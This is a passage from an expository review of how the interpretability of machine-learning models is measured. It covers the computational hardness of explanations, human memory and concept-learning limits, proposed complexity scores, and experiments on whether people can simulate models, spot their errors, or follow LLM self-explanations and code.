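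*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that rule lists and rule sets are much harder to explain than decision trees, even though they seem simpler. One reason is that rules can overlap, so just checking whether a set of rules covers every input is coNP-complete. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that several kinds of explanation become tractable for a combination of only a few trees, but not for a combination of a few linear models. Allowing a small chance of error can also make the task harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that a fast method can find a set of inputs in a decision tree that settles the output and from which no input can be dropped, but that the problem is NP-hard if the set only has to settle the output with high probability.

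A rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review the results on such explanations and prove that, under certain assumptions, even approximate answers are hard to compute. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that, for several kinds of explanation, checking whether an explanation is of that kind is coNP-complete when the model is written as a logical formula. A lender can show that a proposed change would work by running the model once, but showing that no smaller change would work may be infeasible for a network. A rule that asks for a change that works is therefore much easier to enforce than one that asks for the smallest.

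### Which assumptions these results need

These hardness results all depend on unproved assumptions. Most of the comparisons in the table hold if P differs from NP, but the comparison of trees with networks on the smallest sufficient set needs the stronger assumption that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ. If P equals NP, every computation in the first three rows is fast.

None of these entries depends on the exponential time hypothesis. But because that hypothesis has been refuted, calling a problem "NP-complete" no longer supports the claim that every method for solving it takes exponential time. The term means that no method is fast if P and NP differ.

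For a combination of k trees, some explanations take polynomial time for each fixed k, but the exponent may grow with k. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* argues that this growth is unavoidable by proving that the problems are hard for W[1] or its complement. Researchers believe that no method avoids the growth for problems this hard. That belief may still be true, but it has lost its best-known support, the exponential time hypothesis, which implied it.

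Barceló and colleagues also compare shallow networks with deep ones. The ordinary complexity classes cannot distinguish the two, since all the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. They therefore use a finer series of classes, named W(Maj), and show that the smallest change is harder to find for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6. This result assumes that each class in the series is strictly larger than the one before, which nobody has proved, and it covers only networks whose weights have few digits.

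### A computer in place of the person

Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a formal notion to compare with what people already believe about interpretability, not as the right definition of it. The comparison is looser than it appears in the table, because the measure is of computing time relative to the model's size. The coin-flip table has about a million questions when written as a decision tree. A computer can quickly find the smallest input change that flips any of the tree's outputs, but no person could read the tree. A linear model with ten inputs has only 1,024 input combinations, so a computer can count its completions at once even though the general problem is #P-complete. Models that people can read are nearly always small enough that the complexity class makes no difference.

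The measures are more informative about people when they show that something is impossible. If no program can predict a model within a day on a large computer, a person with that computer and no extra information can't either. The contents of the cipher table are secure for this reason. Showing that a program can predict a model is much less informative, because a program that does so in a second may have a million parameters and its user may learn nothing from it.

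No single rate converts a computer's steps into a person's. A person recognises a handwritten 4 at a glance, which takes a program many thousands of operations, but needs minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a computer does in a few billionths of a second. One could still try to set the time limit at human scale by assuming one pencil-and-paper step per second, which allows 600 steps in ten minutes. Parity's 20 steps fit within that limit, while the cipher, at a thousand or more steps per output, looks like noise even to a person who has the key. This matches the earlier ranking of the four functions by the work they take.

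## Scoring a model against the limits of human memory and learning

Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind at once and how hard they find it to learn a rule from examples. Several researchers have turned these findings into scores that a program can calculate from a model's written form. The scores are human-relative, but they don't require recruiting test readers for each new model.

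### Seven items or four

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and repeated it back. They could repeat about seven items for many kinds of material. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions a program from the 1990s that learned chess endgame strategies under a similar limit of seven plus or minus two clauses per definition.

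Cowan (2001) argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* that the true limit of working memory, the small store people use while reasoning, is only three to five items. In an ordinary memory test, people remember more by rehearsing the list or grouping its items, so Cowan relied on experiments that make this difficult, for example by having people keep repeating a single word while the list is presented.

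Researchers still disagree about how many items working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a test that usually gives about four items with one that usually gives six or seven. When they showed the material only briefly in the first test, the two estimates differed by about one item. They think the missing item is the procedure, which people have to keep in mind along with the things they are asked to remember. If so, someone who applies a model's rule from memory has less room for the inputs than the usual figure suggests.

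These numbers limit how much a reader can combine at one moment, not the size of a model. Cowan excluded tests in which the items stay in view, as they do in a printed decision tree. Parity has 20 inputs, but a reader has to combine very little at one moment to compute it.

### Why a limit in bits does not work

The items in these experiments are chunks, which Cowan defines as collections of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person is holding in mind. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve items to most readers, but four to an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS.

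Miller first expected memory to hold a fixed amount of information. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, and a word drawn from a list of 1,000 carries about 10, so people should have remembered two or three such words, but they remembered five. The table also includes two cases of intensive practice, one from Miller's article and one from *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which followed one person through more than 230 hours of training.

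| Material | Items recalled | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 9 | 9 |
| Decimal digits | 7 | 23 |
| Short words from a list of 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| Binary digits, one highly practised person | 40 | 40 |
| Decimal digits, after 230 hours of practice | 79 | 262 |

The psychologist Sidney Smith remembered the 40 binary digits by drilling himself in renaming groups of digits, so that 101 became 5, and then remembering the new names. Other people who studied such a scheme for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than Smith and Miller had expected. Miller concluded that the renaming has to become almost automatic, or people lose the next group while translating the last one.

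A limit of k bits, like the one in Rao's definition of interpretability, therefore varies with the material and with training, even for one person. Counting chunks avoids this problem but requires knowing what the reader already treats as a unit. *What's magic about magic numbers?* (2012) proposes defining a chunk as a unit in a maximally compressed code, which would connect memory limits to Kolmogorov complexity, though the person would still have to know the code.

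Bits do measure a different human limit well. When people have to identify a single tone, brightness or length without anything to compare it with, they can tell only a handful of levels apart, no matter how many are used. Miller gives 2.3 bits for brightness, or about five levels. A heat map that uses brightness to show how much each part of a picture mattered to a model may store 256 levels, but a reader who looks at one spot can identify only about five.

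### Learning a concept from examples

If people remember things by compressing them, concepts with short descriptions should be easier to learn. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested this with pictures of amoebas. Each amoeba had three or four features, each with two possible values, such as large or small nuclei. Each concept was a species defined by a logical rule about the features.

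For each concept, people had between 10 and 20 seconds to study a screen showing every possible amoeba, with the members of the species above and the rest below. They then saw the same amoebas one at a time and had to say which ones belonged to the species. Feldman tested 41 types of concept on 215 people. These included every type with three or four features and two to four members, counting types that differ only by swapping or reversing features as the same. Most types also appeared in a reversed version, in which the larger group was the species.

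Feldman measured a concept by its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". Length counts every appearance of a feature, so "large, or dark and round" has a length of three. People made more mistakes as complexity rose, and fewer when the objects that belonged to the concept were the smaller group. Together the two factors explained half of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.50). Within single families of concepts, complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variation, but two of the six families contain only three types, few enough for a straight line to fit easily.

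Explaining half of the variation is a strong result for a measure with no adjustable parameters, and Feldman attributed the other half to unknown strategies. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called this an important result in a restricted domain and asked how far it extends to other kinds of concept. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, partly answered this by testing a wide range of two-dimensional concepts, some regular and some highly irregular. They found that description length again gave a good account of how well people learned them.

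### Which connectives to allow

The result depends on the choice of "and", "or" and "not" as the connectives. Six of Feldman's types, those with three features and four members, illustrate this. Psychologists had studied them since 1961 and knew that people find type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which are about equal, and type VI hardest. In the table, a, b and c are features that an object can have or lack. In the last column, "exactly one of" is also allowed as a connective.

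| Type | Which objects belong | Feldman's length | Shortest length | With "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | those without a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | those with both a and b, or neither | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | those with neither a nor c, or with c but not b | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | those that lack at least two features | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | those that have a exactly when they have both b and c | 6 | 6 | 3 |
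| VI | those with an even number of features | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Feldman's lengths match the human order of difficulty perfectly. But finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general, so Feldman used shortcuts such as factoring. As a result, two of the formulas are longer than necessary. With the shorter versions, types II and III tie, although people find type II easier. Feldman's lengths may fit better because people don't find the shortest formula either.

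Adding "exactly one of" distorts the ranking far more. Type VI, which is parity for three features, drops from ten to three and so looks easier than types III and IV. The reason to leave this connective out is that people seem to find it hard, not that it is any less well defined than "or".

Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity, not a uniquely human bias. The last column is evidence against this conclusion. The choice of reference machine matters most for formulas this short, and Feldman's choice happened to suit people. The choice of features matters too. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) describe this research as measuring concepts that combine simple perceptual features. If every amoeba with an even number of features also had a visible tail, type VI would have a length of one, and people would presumably learn it immediately.

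Description length can predict human difficulty if the description language is close to the one people think in. Using it to predict how hard a model is for readers requires evidence about people, such as Feldman's, to justify the choice of language. A short Python program is weaker evidence that people will find a model easy, because Python's built-in sum and remainder make parity look trivial.

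### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues wanted to predict when an explanation helps people and when it makes them less accurate. They define the effect of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who studied it minus that of people who learned from the same examples alone, and they call the explanation harmful if the effect is negative. They conjecture that explanations help only within a "cognitive window", which has one limit for learning the explanation and another for applying it.

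Their explanations come from a program that learns logical rules. It builds each rule, or clause, from a template with slots, and fills the slots with concepts it already has. If there are m templates with at most 1 + j slots each, and p concepts, there are at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. Suppose n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group of people can understand. The group's limit is then the number of possible rule sets of that size:

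B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n).

In their experiment, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so there were 32 possible clauses, or 5 bits per clause. B is 1,048,576 (20 bits) for a group that can handle four clauses and 1,024 (10 bits) for a group that can handle two. The limit is thus a description length in a code made from concepts the readers have been taught, and it has to be set separately for each group.

The limit for applying an explanation uses a measure of the mental effort of running a program in one's head. A variable counts as 1, a constant counts as 1 per character, and a statement counts as 1 plus the total for everything in it. The effort of answering a question is the sum over all the statements evaluated to reach the answer, plus 1 for the final success or failure.

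Ai and colleagues illustrate this with one move in noughts and crosses. X has the top left, top middle and centre squares, and O has the top right and both bottom corners. X takes the bottom middle square and wins. They score a board as 10, counting 1 for the board itself and 1 for each square.

| What the program evaluates | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: "move", the board, and a variable for the unknown result | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
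| The answer: "move", the old board and the new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Success | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

The two conditions are then as follows:

1. An explanation harms people if it comes from a set of possible rule sets larger than B.
2. An explanation does not help if applying it costs at least as much as solving the problem with the fewest basic concepts that are enough for the task. In noughts and crosses, these are how to move and what a win looks like.

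Ai and colleagues call their cost a variant of Kolmogorov complexity. They assume that complex rules are harder to apply, and their cost, like Kolmogorov's measure, can be calculated from symbols without data about people. Unlike Kolmogorov's measure, the cost in the cognitive window is calculated for a particular program answering a particular question, rather than for the shortest program. It also counts a statement each time the program evaluates it. The cost is therefore easy to compute and closer to a running time than to a description length.

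### The Island Game trials

Trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well. Ai and colleagues therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few players are likely to notice.

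Each participant chose moves in 15 positions, trained on others, and then chose moves in 15 rotated and reflected versions of the original positions. A third of the positions could be won in one move, a third in two and a third in three. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, and half also saw explanations in words and pictures. For a win in two moves, the explained strategy was to make a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. A pair is two of the three places needed to win, with the third still free.

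Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The main analysis covers the 58 whose initial scores were near the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. People who saw explanations did better on wins in two moves (p = 0.028), but their performance fell on wins in three moves (p = 0.005). There was no reliable difference on wins in one move. A second trial with students ended with two people in one group and seven in the other, too few to support any conclusion.

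Thirty of the online participants also described their strategy for six of their moves. The researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, so the figures below understate how well people played overall.

| Moves needed to win | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16 of 28 (57%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Two | 14 of 33 (42%) | 19 of 37 (51%) |
| Three | 15 of 29 (52%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |

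The limit n also came from these descriptions. Few of the online participants could describe more than a small part of the strategy for winning in three moves, and Ai and colleagues set the limit at two clauses for this group and four for the students. The full strategy takes seven clauses, so it comes from a set of about 34 billion possible rule sets, far more than either group's limit allows. The rule for winning in one move takes at least as much effort to apply as the basic solution, so the window predicts no benefit. The rule for winning in two moves is the only one that meets both conditions, and it was the only one that helped.

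The pattern fits the conjecture, but the test is weak. The researchers estimated n from people's trouble with three-move wins and then used it to explain that same trouble. They also tested each condition at only one level of difficulty, and failing to find a benefit among 58 people is not good evidence that there is none. For anyone who writes explanations, the most important finding is that people played worse after reading a correct explanation produced from rules that win the game. That finding depends less on the theory.

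### A score for what the reader already knows

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, base their score on the idea that people learn a procedure by building it from steps they already know. Each step counts as one item however complicated it is inside. The difficulty of a step depends on how many things the reader has to consider together:

load of a step = 1 + earlier steps that feed directly into it + conditions to keep in mind.

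The score is the sum of e^load over all the steps, where e is about 2.718. Higher scores mean less interpretable procedures.

An example is calculating a shop's revenue. A reader who knows only arithmetic multiplies each price by the quantity sold (load 1) and adds up the results (load 2), for a score of e + e². A reader who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results, does this in one step. Conditions raise the load of every step.

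| Task | Reader who knows arithmetic | Reader who knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | 27.5 | 7.4 |
| Only items priced above $10 with more than 100 sold | 74.7 | 20.1 |

They also scored two ways of predicting how someone will rate a film. The first adjusts the average rating for the film and the person, and scores 172 for readers with or without advanced mathematics. The second looks for people with similar tastes, and scores 259 for a reader with advanced mathematics and 360 for one without. The second method predicts ratings somewhat better.

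This score's main advantage over a count of bits or parts is that it accounts for chunking. But Lalor and Guo did not test the scores on people, and they say that another steeply rising function could replace the exponential. Using squares instead changes the scores from 172 and 259 to 60 and 102. The order stays the same, but the size of the gap means little because it depends on the function chosen.

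A larger problem is that repeating a step over a whole list adds nothing to the score. Lalor and Guo defend this by arguing that a thousand more repetitions are more work for a computer but no harder for a person to understand. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, as in the revenue example, so it scores 10.1 whether it has ten coefficients or ten thousand. Lalor and Guo suggest that a regulator could cap the score of lending algorithms for readers with a high-school education. A lender could meet such a cap with a linear model that has thousands of coefficients.

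### Scoring the rule and parity

All three measures can be applied to the 20-input rule and to parity. The last column is for a reader who already has a concept of oddness. In the formula, that concept is "exactly one of", and in the other two measures it is a single step that tests whether a list has an odd number of 1s.

| Measure | Rule | Parity | Parity with oddness ready-made |
|---|---|---|---|
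| Length of the shortest formula | 3 | 400 to 448 | 20 |
| Cost of one output, following Ai and colleagues | 45 to 89 | about 500 | 23 |
| Lalor and Guo's score | 17.5 | 10.1 | 2.7 |

The costs in the middle row assume that every statement includes all 20 inputs, as every move in noughts and crosses includes the whole board. Checking one input then adds 22 to the rule's cost, and parity needs 20 steps at 24 or 25 each. In the bottom row, the rule takes three steps ("not", "and", "or"), while parity takes two: adding up the inputs and checking whether the total is odd.

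Parity is more than a hundred times as complex as the rule by the formula, but simpler than the rule by Lalor and Guo's score. Each measure is reasonable for a different task. Feldman's participants had to discover a concept from examples, and someone who saw only a list of 20-input cases would be very unlikely to discover parity. Lalor and Guo's reader already has the procedure and only needs to understand it, which takes one sentence for parity. The effort of working out an output depends on whether the reader can see at a glance that a row of 20 switches has an odd number on. Almost nobody can, so about 500 is the realistic figure, and 23 applies to a reader who has a machine to do the counting.

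## Testing whether people can follow a model

Formula length leads to the opposite prediction from Lalor and Guo's score about whether people will find parity harder than the rule. Researchers can test such predictions by giving people a model and recording what they can do with it.

### Designing a test

The first choice is the task. The table gives four possible questions about the 20-input rule, for a case where inputs 1 and 3 are on and the others are off.

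| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict an output | What does the model output? | 1 |
| Check an output | Someone reports an output of 0. Is that what the rule gives? | No |
| Say what would change it | Would switching input 3 off change the output? | No, because input 1 is on and input 2 is off |
| Spot an error | Is this output right for this case? | It depends on what the model is for |

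A reader needs to know something about the world, as well as the model, to spot a model's errors. For example, someone who can apply a lender's rule perfectly may not know whether it is a good rule.

The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. Recruit readers who resemble the people who will use the model, and decide which tools they may use.
2. Choose inputs on which guessing does badly. Slack and colleagues chose theirs so that half the correct answers were "yes" and a small change to the input flipped the output half the time.
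3. Assign people at random to see the explanation or to work without it.
4. Set a time limit, or let people take as long as they like and record how long they take.
5. Score each prediction against the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong.
6. Ask how confident people are in each answer.
7. Publish the hypotheses and the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data.

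*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the scoring rule in step 5 to a model that identifies birds. A participant who names the bird correctly gets no credit if the model names a different one. On a four-point scale, participants' confidence averaged 2.95 when their answers were correct and 2.32 when they were wrong, so they had some idea of when they were right.

The comparison group in step 3 matters because a birdwatcher could score well without reading the explanation. Testing the same people before and after, as in the study of grandmasters and AlphaZero, is a weaker design because people also improve with practice.

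Useful tests also need more people than researchers often recruit. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 60% to 70%. If each person answers one question, a researcher needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level.

### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of a rule set make it hard to use. They told people that a machine-learning system had worked out aliens' food preferences or medical treatments, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question gave three observations about an alien and a set of rules. One rule, for example, recommended dairy or vegetables when it was rainy and the alien was grumpy. People then predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation was correct,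 or said whether changing an observation would change its correctness.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly when the rules became more complex. The ranges cover the food and medical versions.

| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
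| One more item in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more concept built from several observations | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| Defining those concepts by name instead of writing them out each time | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of each observation | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |

New concepts had a statistically reliable effect in both versions, as did naming them. Length had reliable effects in only one version, and repetition had no reliable effect in either.

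It is surprising that new names slowed readers down, because a name can shorten an explanation. Each definition added a line, but at about a second per line, the extra lines account for only a few seconds of the delay. Readers also had to look up each name, and every question was about a different alien, so they had little chance to get used to the names. Someone reading an explanation only once may take longer to use a short text with new vocabulary than a longer one without it.

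None of these changes clearly affected accuracy. This is weak evidence that complexity does not cause mistakes, because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed and had already excluded those who struggled. The task had a clearer effect, as people were slower and less accurate when they had to say what a change to the input would do than when they had to predict a recommendation.

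Slack and colleagues compared three types of model by asking 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula converts into yes or no) and a very small neural network. For the regression and the network, people followed an on-screen worksheet to do the arithmetic. The results are for the 930 people who said they had fully tried and who passed a simple addition check.

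| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People's answers about changed inputs to the network were not significantly different from guesses once Slack and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran. The results support the common belief that trees are easier to follow than networks, at least for models this small and in these formats.

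Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy, the number of operations a computer performs to produce one output. In one of their trees, an input that led through five questions took 17 operations and one that led through ten took 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of operation counts that did not overlap, so nobody can tell from these data whether people did worse on networks because of the extra operations or the type of model.

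People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations to work through, and some spent over half an hour on one. Working out an output of the cipher table by hand is far harder.

### When a visible model hides an error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether people who can predict a model also notice when it goes wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had two features for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw its coefficients, while others saw only its predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation could explain any difference between groups.

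Participants predicted the model's price best when it had two visible coefficients, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. They did worst when it had eight visible coefficients, even worse than participants who saw none. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments that measured it.

Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. People who saw the model's two coefficients followed it no more closely than people who used the hidden eight-feature model, although everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model's predictions.

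The error-spotting test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price far too high. In the table, "corrected less" means that people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not.

| Participants | Setting | Effect of showing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
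| 750 | The same prices divided by ten | Corrected less |
| 1,000 | People guessed every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 800 | Half the people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Corrected less without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people predicted the model's price before giving their own, and those who predicted it well had written down a number that was too high. The effect remained in the last experiment, which left out that step, so anchoring on that number cannot be the whole explanation.

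These experiments tested one kind of model on one topic with members of the public, who were given no particular reason to look for faults. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, which showed them that extra bathrooms would produce a bad price. Displaying the coefficients can therefore help an engineer looking for test cases but hinder someone pricing one apartment after another. A high simulatability score is poor evidence that people will catch the model's mistakes while using it.

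### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which is much easier to read than a table of coefficients. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a test in which 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it.

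Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. That gain could easily be due to chance, since detecting a true improvement of that size between two separate groups would take more than 9,000 answers from each. People became much more confident even though their predictions hardly improved. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but some of that increase may come from seeing the questions a second time.

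People's accuracy depended far more on how the question was altered than on whether they saw the explanation. When the altered question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", people were right 82% of the time even without the explanation. When it reversed an assumption behind the original question, they were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than chance. Explanations helped most when they included a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. Other explanations misled people. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly used this comparison to predict GPT-4's answer about police officers.

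*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice faults in a model's written reasoning. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short scenario, a model's moral judgement and its reasoning. The researchers had inserted errors into some of the reasoning. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then how much they agreed with the judgement and trusted the system.

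| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, so a missing step raised the rate by only 24 percentage points. Missing steps were also the most common fault Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone, with phrases such as "it is evident that", cut the odds that readers reported an error by about 39%, but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

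People who agreed with the judgement were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on their agreement instead of scrutinizing the reasoning. The causation may partly run the other way, since someone who spots a contradiction has a reason to disagree. The experiment also tested whether the reasoning looked sound, but sound reasoning can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

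Longer reasoning is even harder to check. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described long chains of reasoning as repetitive and badly organised, and lost track when a model went back to correct itself. Several checked individual steps with a web search or their own knowledge. These checks can show that a statement is false, but not whether the model relied on it.

### Which rules people prefer

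Asking people which explanation they like is quicker than testing them, but it measures preference rather than understanding. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible by showing them pairs of rules that a program had learned from data. In one pair, the shorter rule classifies a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise. The longer rule has four conditions: a broad gill, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

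The experiments collected nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people. In the main one, people compared 158 pairs of rules on four subjects. Fürnkranz and colleagues measured the link between length and preference on a scale from −1 (people always prefer the shorter rule) to 1 (they always prefer the longer one). It was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for the quality of life in cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films, so people did not prefer the shorter rules on any subject.

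Part of this preference may come from misreading "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" usually means both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends, so a rule with more conditions can seem to cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but was still 0.28 for mushrooms. The extra questions also raised the failure rate on the entry quiz for mushrooms from 13% to 44%, so the two groups differed in more than their understanding of "and".

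In another experiment, people also saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. They preferred rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of cases. For example, one film rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%). The difference in success rates means almost nothing because the second rule covers so few films, but readers who look only at percentages would choose that rule.

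The earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review seem to conflict because some measured how well people used models and others measured which models people preferred. In a 2011 study, people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently with larger models. In a 1993 study, doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that listed the weight of every factor. In another study, 100 students found larger models more understandable when they knew the subject (employment contracts) and smaller ones when they did not (contact lenses).

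The shortest instructions are not always the easiest to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from the cartoonist Randall Munroe, in which a driver must take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. Those directions are very short, but most drivers would rather have a longer list of street names.

### What software engineers have learned

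Programs are written forms of functions, so research on how programmers read code offers much evidence about proxies for understanding. Companies use these proxies to flag code that needs rewriting. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, Halstead's measures count its symbols, and a newer metric called Cognitive Complexity gives extra weight to nested branches.

The best-known test, by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues, examined 121 metrics, and *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) reports that none correlated significantly with how well people understood the code. Fifty students and 13 professional developers read Java methods, said whether they understood them, and answered three questions about each. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) tabulates the results. People said they understood the code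 in 304 of 440 readings but answered all three questions correctly in only 77, so their own reports greatly overstated their understanding.

Later results are slightly better for some metrics and some kinds of performance. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) tested cognitive complexity against earlier experiments. According to a summary in *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026), the metric correlated with reading time and people's ratings, but less with correct answers. The same summary describes a 2021 brain-imaging study in which cyclomatic complexity did not correlate with activity in any brain area, while the number of lines had a medium correlation with mental load. A 2023 attempt to predict reading time from such metrics was off by about 30% on average. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026)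 found that adding warnings from program-checking tools did not improve predictions of comprehensibility.

De Silva and colleagues had more success predicting which of two pieces of code people would find easier than predicting a score for a single piece. Models that predicted a single score often did no better than simple guessing rules, while the comparison models beat those rules in 96.8% of the set-ups tested when predicting for the average reader. Predictions for individual readers were less reliable. This favours using proxies to compare two explanations, whereas a requirement such as Rao's limit of k bits needs a score for one model alone.

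Any metric calculated from code alone is the same for every reader. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that it also stays the same for one programmer over time, although people understand code better after working with it. *NRevisit* (Hao, 2025) measured the reader instead, using an eye tracker to count how often 35 programmers returned to each region of the code. These counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental load measured from brain activity. That is far stronger than any code metric has achieved, but someone has to read the code before it can be scored.

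Researchers have also begun to check the human tests themselves. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five senior engineers agree on a difficulty ranking for eight pieces of code. The researchers then gave the code to 44 students and compared 14 common measures of understanding with that ranking. The time students took to work out what a program outputs for a given input matched the ranking best. Ratings and written summaries matched it only weakly. Questions about the form of the code, such as how many loops it has, had almost no relation to the ranking or a negative one.

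With only eight pieces of code, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so the order of the 14 measures is uncertain. The experts' ranking is also only a considered opinion. Still, the result supports the forward-simulation test and suggests recording the time as well as the score.

### Which proxies have support

The table covers proxies that researchers have compared with people's performance, not just with their preferences.

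| Proxy | What it predicts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for one output | Time to predict an output, and accuracy for decision trees | One experiment with 930 people and small models |
| New concepts in a rule set | Time to use the rules | Consistent across two versions of one experiment, with no clear effect on accuracy |
| Length of a rule set | Time to use the rules | A small effect, reliable in one version of two |
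| Number of features in a visible linear model | Accuracy in predicting its output | Two large experiments, with no benefit for decisions or error-spotting |
| Length of the shortest logical formula | Accuracy in learning a concept from examples | About half the variation over 41 types of concept, together with the size of the group |
| Cognitive Complexity | Time to read code | A correlation in earlier data, weaker for correct answers |

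Most of the evidence for these proxies is that they predict how long people take. There is less evidence that they predict whether people get the right answer, and none of them has predicted well whether people notice a model's mistakes. Feldman's formula length is the only description length in the table. These experiments did not test file compression, prequential codes or the local learning coefficient.

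### How a test can mislead

A task can be so easy that an explanation can't improve people's predictions. When an altered question was nearly a paraphrase of the original, the volunteers predicting GPT-4 assumed that it would give the same answer, and were usually right. A test of such questions would show no benefit from even a perfect explanation. Researchers can detect this problem by running a small trial without the explanation, because scores will already be close to the maximum.

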